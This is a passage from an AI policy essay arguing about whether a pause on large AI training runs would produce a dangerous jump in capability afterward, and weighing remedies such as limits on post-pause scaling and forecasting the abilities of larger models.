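The size of the jump after a pause depends mainly on how long the pause lasts. If the price of computation keeps halving every two to three years, the same money would buy about a third more computing power after one year, three to six times as much after five years, and ten to 32 times as much after ten. Better algorithms could add far more. At the rate Barnett cites for computer vision, they would multiply the effect of each chip by about 10,000 in a decade. A long pause that stopped large training runs but let research on algorithms continue could therefore end in an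 enormous jump.

Chips would improve and provide this computing power even without a pause. The danger is that a pause would lead companies to skip intermediate models. Without a pause, they might train five models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers could find new problems one at a time. After a long pause, companies might go straight to the fifth model. This would be especially dangerous if safety methods work only on models similar to the ones they were developed on.

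Supporters of a pause reply that it should cover chips and algorithms as well as training. This would reduce the build-up but require much more enforcement. A simpler remedy is to limit how quickly companies can scale up training after the pause. If they could double the computing power of their largest training runs only once every six months, a 32-fold backlog would take at least two and a half years to use up, and they would have to train and test smaller models along the way. But governments would have to keep enforcing the limit after the pause ended, when companies would be most eager to make up for lost time.

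In the most extreme case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models. Restarting in small steps would not help then, because governments could not enforce the steps.

The build-up would matter less if researchers could predict what a much larger model could do. They could test this by forecasting the abilities of a model trained with ten times the computing power of the last one and comparing the forecast with the result. If such forecasts were accurate, including for dangerous skills such as hacking and deception, companies could prepare for a much larger model before training it. Frequent surprises would be a reason to increase computing power in small steps, whether or not there had been a pause.
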